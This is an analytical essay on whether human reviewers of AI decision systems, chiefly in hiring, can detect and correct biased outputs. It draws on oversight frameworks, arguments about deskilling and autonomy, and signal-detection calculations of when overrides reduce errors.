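# Whether human oversight of AI decisions is meaningful when reviewers cannot detect or correct biased outputs

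## What human oversight is for and what makes an output biased

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Employers, hospitals, banks, welfare offices and police forces use AI systems to score or sort people, and many have a reviewer who checks the outputs and can change the result. Lawmakers have come to treat reviewers as a safeguard, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act, and expect them to catch mistaken or unfair decisions.

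How much a reviewer helps varies a good deal. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system called MIDAS, which accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit later found 93 percent of those accusations to be wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the reviewers contributed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

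A recruiter has 1,000 applicants for a job, all of whom have recorded answers to interview questions. An AI system transcribes the recordings, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and puts the fifty highest on a shortlist. The recruiter reviews the shortlist, may remove or add names, and sends the invitations. The numbers in this example are invented, but the set-up follows a worked case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for oversight by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy.

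### Where the reviewer stands

An employer could give this recruiter any of three jobs. She could approve each decision, so that no invitation goes out until she signs off on it. She could monitor the system, which would send the invitations automatically the next morning unless she stopped them. Or she could review results in aggregate, letting the system send invitations all year while she checks every few months who received them and has the system adjusted.

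Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate these arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a "gate". If the decision comes out anyway but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a "switch". Periodic review after the fact also leaves the system running by default, but it can only improve later decisions. Baum and Laux don't treat the length of the delay as relevant. A recruiter who checks a week's invitations before any of them go out can still protect the applicants in that batch, but checking them even an hour after they go out is too late to do so.

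According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), human approval of every decision gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring is quicker but depends on reviewers' vigilance, which fades. Aggregate review can handle large volumes but finds harm to individuals late.

Only the first arrangement puts a human in the loop in the strict sense, meaning that a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect, but the phrase is now used much more broadly. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise developers and commentators for using it to suggest safety without describing what the human does. They want anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence for it. Baum and Laux go further and argue that approval itself is not oversight, because the person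 who approves is part of what makes the process run. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows them and concludes that an approval step people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

This is stricter than ordinary usage, and in practice one person often does both jobs. The recruiter has to finish the shortlist, and she is also supposed to check whether the system that drew it up is fair. These duties can conflict. If she can correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her task of inviting the best candidates gives her a reason to leave it alone. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use almost the same case to show how a role conflict can undermine a reviewer's intentions.

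### When oversight counts as effective

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it, in order to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system. They measure its effectiveness by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". This measure does not include the reviewer's presence, diligence or number of interventions.

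A recruiter's rate of overrides (decisions to depart from the AI's recommendation) does not show whether she has reduced wrongful exclusions. Suppose that twenty applicants who deserved a place are missing from the shortlist, and that she swaps eight names. If all eight newcomers deserved a place and only three of the people she removed did, wrongful exclusions fall from twenty to fifteen. If only three newcomers deserved a place and all eight of the people she removed did, wrongful exclusions rise to twenty-five. Her override rate is the same in both cases. A recruiter who changes nothing may also have done her job well. Baum and Laux point out that watching without intervening still has value, because the reviewer would have corrected a defective output had there been one.

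Gaube and colleagues describe three ways of reducing harm, each more demanding than the one before:

- In a handover, the reviewer takes over when the system fails, as when the transcription breaks down and the recruiter listens to the recordings herself.
- In error detection, the system keeps running and the reviewer has to spot the outputs that are inadequate.
- Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the correct outputs and rejecting the incorrect ones, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

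The definition does not specify how much reduction is sufficient. Baum and Laux, who use a similar definition, admit that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Applying the definition also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the reviewer, which an employer does not normally see.

Sterz and colleagues also start from the goal of reducing risk, but they focus on the reviewer. They consider a reviewer effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

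The first is causal power, which means the reviewer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The recruiter would have this power if they could overwrite the shortlist. An edit button whose changes the personnel software discards would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A similar problem arose in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

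Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the situation. The recruiter needs to know roughly what the system does, where it tends to go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, and a person may lack it because she is exhausted or because the work is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. The reviewer also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Such a person can meet the other three conditions and do more damage as a result.

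On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A recruiter who had no way of knowing that the scores were skewed was therefore neither an effective reviewer of the skew nor morally responsible for it.

When the problem is bias, the most important condition for effective oversight is epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues say that a reviewer has enough of it when she knows enough to achieve her objectives. This is true almost by definition, and it gives no way to tell in advance which reviewers meet the condition. They defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings call for different amounts of knowledge, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That seems fair for a definition, but experiments are needed to find out whether real reviewers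 know enough to detect bias.

### Wrong outputs, disparities and slanted advice

Three different things can be wrong with what lands on the recruiter's desk, and people tend to call all of them bias.

An output can be wrong without being biased if the same error could happen to anybody. For example, an applicant's cheap microphone might cause the transcription to garble her answers, so that she scores 40 when a clean recording would have earned her 80. The recruiter can correct this error by listening to the recording.

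Outcomes can also differ between groups. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring case, transcription gets even worse when the audio is poor and the applicant's first language is not English, which can lower the applicant's suitability score. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants are native speakers, 400 are not, and the two groups are equally qualified. A proportional shortlist would have about 30 native speakers and 20 others, but the actual one has 36 and 14. Roughly six people have lost a place because of how they speak, but no single file shows which six. The recruiter could read all fifty shortlisted files carefully and agree with every one without noticing the disparity.

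A biased output is part of a systematic skew, such as a tendency to treat equally qualified members of two groups differently. It need not look wrong on its own. "Equally qualified" is the hard part of the definition. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) sets out two standards from the technical literature: individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for people with the same attributes, and group fairness, which requires proportionally similar outcomes for different groups. If the non-native speakers in the pool had, on average, less of the experience the job needs, a shortlist of 36 and 14 might satisfy the first standard and fail the second. Crootof and colleagues add that a system's conclusion can be statistically accurate, given its training data, and still reflect a systemic bias that runs counter to social values. They acknowledge that people disagree about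 which biases are problematic. If an employer has not decided which ones are, its reviewers have no fixed standard to check outputs against.

The skew can come from any of three kinds of bias, which Crootof and colleagues take from a classification by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Pre-existing bias includes past hiring decisions that favoured one group. Technical bias arises when designers turn a complicated reality into something a computer can process. Emergent bias results from the way users interact with the system. The transcription fault is technical, so a recruiter who knows only about pre-existing bias, and looks for old prejudices in the training data, would miss it.

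The last of the three problems is a consistent slant in advice. Suppose the system prints a short comment under each score, and the comments regularly present an unbroken career as a sign of commitment. No single comment is false. But after some months the recruiter starts to treat a gap in a CV as a warning, and parents and carers fare worse with her even when the system has scored them well. The EDPS observes that recommendations, in recruitment among other fields, can subtly steer how a person views the available options. Baum and Laux describe a similar case in intensive care, where a clinician oversees an early-warning system for so long that its models reshape her own sense of which patients are in danger, and the change persists even when she overrides the system. The clinician is hypothetical, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. This is the most awkward problem for oversight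 because the reviewer's standard for judging the advice comes partly from the advice itself.

### What oversight offers besides fewer errors

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, only one of which is correcting the system's mistakes. The human can also act as a backstop in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, respect the dignity of the people concerned, bear responsibility, slow the process down, link the system to its users, preserve a job for a person, or serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop today mainly fill this last role.

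Some of these purposes make oversight worthwhile even when the reviewer catches few errors. One is the chance to contest a decision. A rejected applicant who can reach the recruiter can ask for reasons and explain that her connection failed halfway through the interview, which the recruiter might never have learned from the file. There is some evidence that people care about having a human involved. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in a study cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI took part in it, although the origin of the data mattered far more to them.

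Dignity is harder to define. The strong form of the argument is that a significant decision made by a machine reduces a person to an object, and that the mere presence of a human decision-maker helps prevent this. In the weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the value comes from what the human does, such as hearing the applicant out or considering her circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues make a related case for empathy, with the example of a manager who gives a bereaved employee more time where a system would only record missed deadlines.

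The third purpose is accountability. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable, so Corrêa and colleagues see the reviewer as someone who can answer for the result. This works only if the reviewer could have changed the result. Crootof and colleagues would hold a person responsible who had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes a "liability sponge", a term they take from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the American destroyer USS *John McCain* and another ship, which killed ten sailors. A confusing new navigation system had let control of the steering pass between stations unnoticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the system across its destroyers.

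So these other purposes depend partly on the same abilities as error correction. A recruiter who does not know why an applicant scored 40 can be polite to the applicant, but any reason the recruiter gives will be a rationalisation. Keeping a reviewer for the sake of dignity or accountability also does not show that anyone is catching biased outputs. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, a critic of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, who worries that such policies can legitimise flawed algorithms.

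### The four steps of a review

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. A reviewer who faces a possibly biased output has to carry out these four steps.

1. **Judge.** The recruiter forms a view of her own about what the job requires and how well an applicant meets it.
2. **Notice.** She sees that an output conflicts with that view, or that many outputs together form a skew. The relevant information has to be available to her, she has to pick it out, and she has to interpret it correctly.
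3. **Decide.** She chooses whether to follow the recommendation or override it.
4. **Correct.** She replaces the output with something better, and the change takes effect.

A failure at any step lets the biased output through. If the recruiter completed each of the four steps in 80% of the cases that reached it, she would correct only about 41 of every 100 biased outputs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). This figure does not account for any harm she does by overriding correct outputs.

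## The argument that using AI weakens the judgement oversight depends on

The first of the four steps requires the recruiter to form her own view of an applicant. After two years, the scoring system she is supposed to check may have strongly influenced how she forms that view. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that AI can affect people in many skilled jobs in this way. They look at AI decision support, which covers any case where a person uses an AI output to make a decision, such as a doctor responding to a sepsis alert or a judge ruling on parole.

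Buijsman and colleagues examine the autonomy of the person who makes the decision. Most earlier work had looked at the people a decision affects, such as job candidates, or at how AI affects a person's autonomy over their whole life. They do not offer a theory of human oversight, and applying their conclusion to reviewers requires an extra premise.

### Autonomy in one field

In their account, autonomy is the ability to make decisions and act on values that are significantly one's own. Its two parts are competence, the ability to make informed judgements, and authenticity, which means that a person's values are her own and do not result from distortion or illegitimate outside influence.

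Both can vary from one field to another, so Buijsman and colleagues speak of domain-specific autonomy. A recruiter might lose some of her ability to judge applicants and still manage her money as independently as before.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, uses "autonomy" for a reviewer's freedom to choose when and how she checks a system. A recruiter could have plenty of that freedom but lack the competence to use it.

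### Missing failure signals

People use a familiar tool without thinking about it until something goes wrong. Buijsman and colleagues borrow the philosopher Martin Heidegger's terms for this. A tool in smooth use is "ready-to-hand", and a tool that users notice because it has broken down is "present-at-hand". Skilled users switch between fluent use and critical checking at the right moments, but they need some sign of when to switch.

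People can tell when a shovel is failing because they can see the damage or the shovel feels wrong in the hand. An MRI scanner is much more complicated, but radiologists learn how it fails. If they see that a patient is not holding their breath, they know this will spoil the image and can pause the scan. Pilots have indicator lights and know by heart what to do when one comes on. Cockpit automation can still fail in ways nobody prepared the pilots for. When this happened on the Boeing 737 Max, they did not know what was failing or how to correct it. Buijsman and colleagues point out that people recognised this as a serious design error. Most AI systems do not give users warning signs that they are failing.

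AI failures have patterns, but a user usually cannot tell whether the case in front of her fits one. Systems become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and image classifiers rely so heavily on colour and texture that they mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas. Confidence scores are not a dependable guide, since tiny changes to an input can produce a wildly wrong answer with high confidence. The user is left with a general claim about the system's reliability, and even if it is right 90 percent of the time, she does not know which tenth of its outputs to question.

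Buijsman and colleagues connect this to metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A feeling of doubt makes people slow down and look again. If an output prompts no doubt, they carry on and feel that the work is going well, whether or not it is. Some accept wrong recommendations, which is automation bias, and others reject correct ones. In the recruiter's case, a score of 40 looks the same whether the applicant answered badly or the transcription garbled her answers.

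The difference between AI and older machines is one of degree. A badly calibrated thermometer also gives wrong readings without warning, but its owner can test it against boiling water. A recruiter seldom has a comparable way to test an AI's rating of a candidate's suitability for a job.

### Skills and values over time

Competence can also decline over months and years. When a system does part of the work, people get less practice at it and may take in less of the information that keeps their judgement sharp. They may also lose confidence in their own decisions without it. Buijsman and colleagues call these two effects cognitive and metacognitive deskilling, and cite studies of auditors, doctors and financial professionals, among others. A person with both problems is less able to see that an output is wrong and less willing to reject it when they do. Newcomers may never acquire the skill.

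Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI is different because calculators are far more reliable and their serious failures are easier to spot. People also learn arithmetic before they come to depend on calculators, so they keep a general feel for numbers. A shopper whose calculator shows £4,000 for a basket of groceries knows that something has gone wrong, but a recruiter who sees a score of 40 that should have been 80 has no such feel to rely on. Buijsman and colleagues think pilots, who have to keep practising, are a better comparison for high-risk work that a person and an AI system do jointly.

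The discussion of authenticity starts with an example by the philosopher Karlan. A hiring manager at a technology company uses a résumé filter to cut 250 applicants down to five or six. She is committed to treating all candidates fairly, but such filters are prone to bias, so she may have acted against her values without knowing it, even though those values have not changed.

Buijsman and colleagues are more concerned that AI systems might slowly change people's values without their noticing. People's values change all the time, and philosophers disagree about what makes a change authentic. Buijsman and colleagues settle for one basic condition: the person must be able, at least in principle, to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot compare the new value with her most central commitments, and so can neither endorse nor reject it. As evidence that unnoticed changes occur, they cite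 experiments in which people kept an AI system's bias after the system was gone, or took on the slant of a writing assistant, mostly without noticing.

They regard this as worse than a loss of skill. Skills may come back, sometimes as soon as the system is gone. A change in someone's values is harder for her to detect, and she may resist undoing it because she now holds two competing sets of values.

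This is the weakest part of the argument. The experiments were short, and Buijsman and colleagues only postulate that shifts accumulate over repeated use. Failing to notice a shift is also different from being unable in principle to notice it. Participants who missed the writing assistant's slant might have recognised it at once if somebody had pointed it out. This difference matters less for oversight, because a reviewer who has not noticed a shift will not correct for it.

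### From autonomy to oversight

This does not yet show that oversight suffers, because a recruiter could lose autonomy and still pick better candidates with the system's help. The argument also needs the premise that a check works only if the checker's judgement is partly independent of what she checks. For example, a bookkeeper who compares a column of figures with a copy of it will find only copying errors.

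How many of the system's mistakes a recruiter catches depends on which applicants she misjudges, as well as how many. Suppose, for illustration, that the system scores 100 of the 1,000 applicants wrongly and that the recruiter, working alone, would misjudge 200, making her 80 percent accurate. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she will misjudge about 20 of the 100 wrongly scored applicants and disagree with the system about the other 80. But if she has learned to see applicants as the system does, her 200 mistakes may include all 100 of the system's, and then she will disagree with none of the wrong scores.

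Disagreement is useful only as a reason to look again. If the recruiter replaced every score she disagreed with, the result would be her own judgement, with its 200 mistakes. Independence is not enough by itself either, because a recruiter who objected to scores at random would be independent but no help.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that generative models build and test, lists conditions under which a human review can add independence. For instance, the reviewer should be able to do the task unaided, record her judgement before she sees the machine's recommendation, and belong to a different team from the people who build or run the models.

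Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, apply the concern about autonomy to humans in the loop. They are most worried about people who have seen evidence against a recommendation and follow it anyway. One of their examples is a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has irregular edges, knows that the patient has smoked for years, and still sends the patient home because the system has labelled the nodule benign. If asked to justify this, the radiologist could only say that the system is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues consider that insufficient when the stakes are high, because the person is there to weigh the evidence in the particular case.

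The whole argument can now stand as a list of premises:

1. People decide autonomously in a field only if they have competence and authenticity in it. (Conceptual)
2. Competence includes the ability to tell when to rely on a system and when to question it. (Conceptual)
3. AI systems give few signals of failure, which makes it hard to tell. (Empirical)
4. Using AI over a long period can reduce people's skill and their confidence in their own judgement. (Empirical)
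5. Using AI can shift people's values in ways they cannot notice. (Empirical)
6. People can neither endorse nor reject a shift they cannot notice, so the new values are not authentically theirs. (Conceptual)
7. Using AI can therefore reduce people's autonomy in a field. (From 1 to 6)
8. A check works only if the checker's judgement is partly independent of what she checks. (Conceptual)
9. Reviewers get much of their independence from the skills, alertness and values that AI use can weaken. (Empirical)
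10. Using AI can therefore weaken oversight by the people who use it. (From 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9)

Buijsman and colleagues argue for the first seven steps, and the last three extend the argument to oversight. The conclusion about oversight does not depend on the one about autonomy. Someone who rejects this philosophical account of autonomy could still accept that AI use makes reviewers' judgement less independent. Autonomy is also not enough for good oversight, since the racist admissions reviewer whom Sterz and colleagues imagine may be fully autonomous, and his judgement is certainly independent of the system's.

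The argument identifies ways in which using AI might make oversight worse, but only measurement can establish how much worse it gets, or how quickly.

### A related argument about hiring

In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) reach a similar conclusion from their own experiment. More than 500 people chose between job candidates with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Wilson and Caliskan define autonomy as the ability to make one's own decisions without coercion or hidden influence.

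Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3 percent of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7 percent of the time. They chose mostly white candidates 90.4 percent of the time when the system favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, and mostly non-white candidates 90.7 percent of the time when it favoured non-white candidates. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that AI seriously threatens people's ability to decide for themselves, and that rules requiring a human in the loop do not adequately address this.

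They state the assumption behind this inference, that participants without AI were drawing on their own beliefs and values. That may be only partly true. People who saw little difference between the candidates would also have split about evenly, and for them a recommendation may have broken a tie without overriding any belief. Still, someone who lets a racially biased system break all her ties will make a racially biased set of choices, whatever she believes about fairness.

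The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's judgement can lose its independence while they use a system. It measured choices made with the AI present, so it resembles Karlan's case of the hiring manager more than the slow change of values that worries Buijsman and colleagues.

### Whether good joint results are enough

An employer might reply that the recruiter's independence doesn't matter as long as she and the system together choose the right people. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses several philosophers who take a similar view in the debate over whether AI systems have to be explainable. London, for example, argues that if doctors prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed. Krishnan adds that discrimination can be found by looking at how outcomes are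 distributed, without any explanation of how the system works.

Buijsman answers that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person decides with its help. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time in the group without AI and 53.9 percent of the time with help from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. Participants who disagreed with the system kept their first answer in 72 percent of cases. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those with an 85 percent accurate system did worse, spent less time and clicked less than those with a 75 percent accurate one.

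The recruiters relied on their system too much, but the people judging hotel reviews would have done better by relying on theirs more. So the evidence shows that people and AI systems do not automatically perform well together, and it leaves open what to do when they do.

Even then, one reason to care about independence is that average accuracy can hide a skew. In the recruiter's shortlist, six non-native speakers lose their places to six native speakers. Those twelve wrong decisions out of 1,000 lower accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Another reason is that results can change when the system or the pool of applicants does. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that immediate decision quality is not a sufficient test of tools meant to support oversight, because those tools might also undermine oversight.

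The objection succeeds in some settings. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify, and that human intervention might then be undesirable. They also discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 trained pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. In 67 cases, an expert gave up an independent assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. Deferring did slightly more harm than good, and a somewhat better system could have changed that. If a system is good enough for people to defer to it, an employer should not also count the person who defers as a safeguard.

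### Different information and different errors

Perhaps a reviewer needs information the system lacks more than good judgement. A junior clerk who can play the interview recording will catch a garbled transcript that an expert recruiter who sees only the score would miss. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes errors that are almost impossible to recognise from the document alone and are found only when somebody checks the court judgment or paper it cites.

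This objection is largely right, but it is consistent with the independence premise, because independence can come from seeing different evidence or making different mistakes, as well as from skill. In the numerical example, the recruiter made twice as many mistakes as the system but could still question 80 of the system's 100 wrong scores.

But a reviewer with different information still needs some judgement. With 1,000 recordings to choose from, the clerk needs some reason to open the right one. And sometimes there is nothing further to look up. If the system's comments treat a career break as a sign of low commitment, everyone can see the break, and the disagreement is about what it means. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) makes the general point that oversight involves moral deliberation as well as technical and organisational control. Moral deliberation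 requires the reviewer to have values that did not come from the system.

People and machines may also make the same mistakes even before the people have used AI. Human recruiters are known to show the attraction effect, in which an extra option that should be irrelevant changes which of the others they prefer. Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested language models for the same effect and found that irrelevant alternatives biased their choices too. A recruiter who has never used AI may therefore share this weakness with the system she checks.

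### Biased reviewers and harmless dependence

Recruiters were not neutral before AI arrived. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) describes hiring as having a long history of discrimination. If a recruiter used to mark candidates down for being mothers, an AI system that changed her mind might make her decisions fairer.

The argument about oversight can hold even if the recruiter's earlier judgement was poor, as long as it was partly her own. Recruiters with different prejudices make different mistakes, and some will notice what others miss. If they all absorb the biases of one widely used system, they will tend to miss the same things. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, participants without AI divided their choices almost evenly by race, so on average the biased system created a skew rather than replacing an existing one.

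The objection is stronger against the claim about authenticity. People absorb prejudices from parents, colleagues and newspapers, often without noticing. By the standard Buijsman and colleagues propose, a prejudice that someone could not become aware of would be no more authentic if it came from a person than if it came from AI, so the standard isn't specific to AI.

Buijsman and colleagues also accept that some dependence is harmless. Their example is a programmer who becomes worse at writing code alone but produces better code with an AI assistant. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, likewise think people may give up part of their autonomy, provided they can decide when and in what form. They worry that people may give up too much, either because they have no real choice about using a system or because they come to rely on it out of overconfidence or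 weariness. A recruiter faces both problems if her employer requires her to use the scores and she stops questioning them late in the afternoon.

The effect on autonomy also depends on the user's competence. *Infringements of AI on epistemic autonomy* compares a nine-year-old and a professional editor who both use the writing assistant Grammarly. The child's autonomy is minimal, while the editor's remains high because the editor is competent to judge the suggestions. The paper also warns of "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent while still believing in their own competence.

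Dependence on AI is harmless when it affects skills that a person does not need for checking its output. A recruiter can safely forget how to format a shortlist, for example. But a reviewer is often checking the same task she has handed over. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that people will always delegate the same narrow skill first. It finds no sure remedy, because people have good reason to use a system that frees up a lot of their judgement for other work.

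Even the example of the programmer is less reassuring than it was. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Google reports that AI generates 75 percent of its new code and that engineers approve it. Those engineers now review code that AI wrote, and Buijsman and colleagues themselves say that people need coding skills to diagnose problems in a program.

### A published reply

Sass (2025) replied to *Autonomy by Design* in the same journal. According to the summary in *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), Sass wants systems to explain their outputs and estimate how uncertain each one is, and wants professionals to learn to use this information. Users would then know when to think harder. If this worked, it would supply the failure signals that AI systems lack.

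Buijsman and colleagues agree that warnings about uncertainty would help, but they think Sass puts too much of the burden on users and too little on the people who design the work. Drivers of self-driving cars are supposed to watch them constantly, but because the cars rarely make mistakes, drivers stop paying attention and react more slowly. Reviewers who have little to do except wait for a warning may also become less attentive, especially if their employer rewards quick decisions. Buijsman and colleagues say it is an open question whether warnings about uncertainty will have this effect.

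As an alternative, they suggest letting the system decide the cases where its uncertainty is low and having people review only the rest. This would give reviewers more engaging work, but it is risky if the system is biased. A system trained on years of decisions against applicants with career breaks could give them low scores with very little uncertainty, and no reviewer would see those cases.

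## Why biased outputs are hard to notice

Biased outputs that reach a reviewer are mixed in with a much larger number of sound ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) examines how people pick them out using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether they have heard a faint tone. The paper uses "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and argues that effective oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably.

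### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

A reviewer can pass a wrong output or object to a correct one, just as a person listening for a faint tone can miss it or report one when there was only noise. Her hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs she flags, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs she flags. Neither rate is enough to judge her by, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

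In the standard model, each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and she objects once her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, two numbers describe the reviewer:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

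Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. She tends to let outputs pass if c is positive and to object to them if c is negative.

A reviewer's total number of errors does not show whether they tend to miss wrong outputs or change correct ones. A reviewer who misses 40 wrong outputs and makes 10 correct ones wrong leaves 50 errors, and so does one who misses 10 and makes 40 wrong. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this point to the design of AI advice, noting that people using two different systems can be equally accurate while requiring different amounts of evidence, and that expertise in the field does not protect them from this shift.

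Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes/no recommendations about whom to interview, and 50 of them are wrong. The recruiter flags 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the correct ones, a d′ of about 1.53, and she reverses everything she flags. She corrects 30 wrong recommendations and misses 20. She also reverses 95 of the 950 correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 115.

This recruiter has some skill, because she is six times as likely to flag a wrong recommendation as a correct one. But correct recommendations are nineteen times as common, so most of the ones she flags are correct.

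### The break-even rule

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. Out of N outputs, the reviewer corrects p × H × N and spoils (1 − p) × F × N. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if pH is greater than (1 − p)F, or in other words if

H/F > (1 − p)/p

With 5 percent of outputs wrong, the right-hand side is 19, while the recruiter's ratio is 6. She would reduce errors only if more than one output in seven were wrong. The rule assumes a yes/no recommendation, where reversing a wrong answer always corrects it. A reviewer who corrects scores or written text may replace one error with another, so she needs a higher ratio.

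The two kinds of mistake may also differ in how much harm they do. If leaving a wrong output in place costs M and spoiling a correct one costs S, the rule becomes

H/F > (1 − p)/p × S/M

The recruiter's ratio of 6 is then good enough if a missed error is at least 3.2 times as harmful as a spoiled output (19 ÷ 6). A hospital could reasonably accept that ratio when a missed error is an undetected tumour and a false alarm is a second scan. In hiring, an employer and a rejected applicant would probably disagree about how much worse a missed error is (M). The harm also depends on what happens after a flag. If a flagged case goes to a colleague who usually gets it right, a false alarm does little damage beyond wasting some time.

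Objecting less often would help the recruiter only slightly. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the best threshold from how often the thing to be detected occurs, the person's sensitivity, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses the threshold as a likelihood ratio. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best ratio is again (1 − p)/p, so the recruiter should object only when what she sees is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one. With her d′ of 1.53, she would then flag about 12 percent of the wrong recommendations and 0.4 percent of the correct ones. She would correct about six errors and introduce about three, reducing the total from 50 to 47.

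With a perfectly placed threshold, the reviewer does no harm but contributes almost nothing. To do much better, she needs more sensitivity, which requires better information or judgement.

### Rare errors

The same recruiter, with H at 0.60 and F at 0.10, would be very useful alongside a bad system:

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | H/F needed | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
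| 300 | 2.3 | 180 | 70 | 190 |
| 100 | 9 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 50 | 19 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 10 | 99 | 6 | 99 | 103 |

As the system gets better, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs she could wrongly change. To keep catching 60 percent of the errors without increasing the total number, she would have to keep her false-alarm rate below 3.2 percent when 50 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and below 0.6 percent when 10 are. With her present sensitivity and 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, she would do best to object about once in 5,000 cases.

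In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how often doctors who diagnose 80 percent of patients correctly could spot the mistakes of a system that diagnoses 90 percent correctly. Doctors who overruled the system at every disagreement would double its errors, like the recruiter who replaced every score she disagreed with. Sterz and colleagues mention the irony that developers often build such systems to overcome the imperfections of human experts, who then have to supervise them.

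According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, when a system is more accurate than people are alone, people usually improve with its help but do worse than the system would have done without them. Studies have found this in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. The article draws on work by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey (2025) on highly reliable decision support, which Gaube and colleagues cite as evidence that reviewers both miss errors and introduce new ones. One reason may be that reviewers object too often because they overestimate how many outputs are wrong. Even people who have seen figures for a system's high accuracy tend to act as though it were less reliable.

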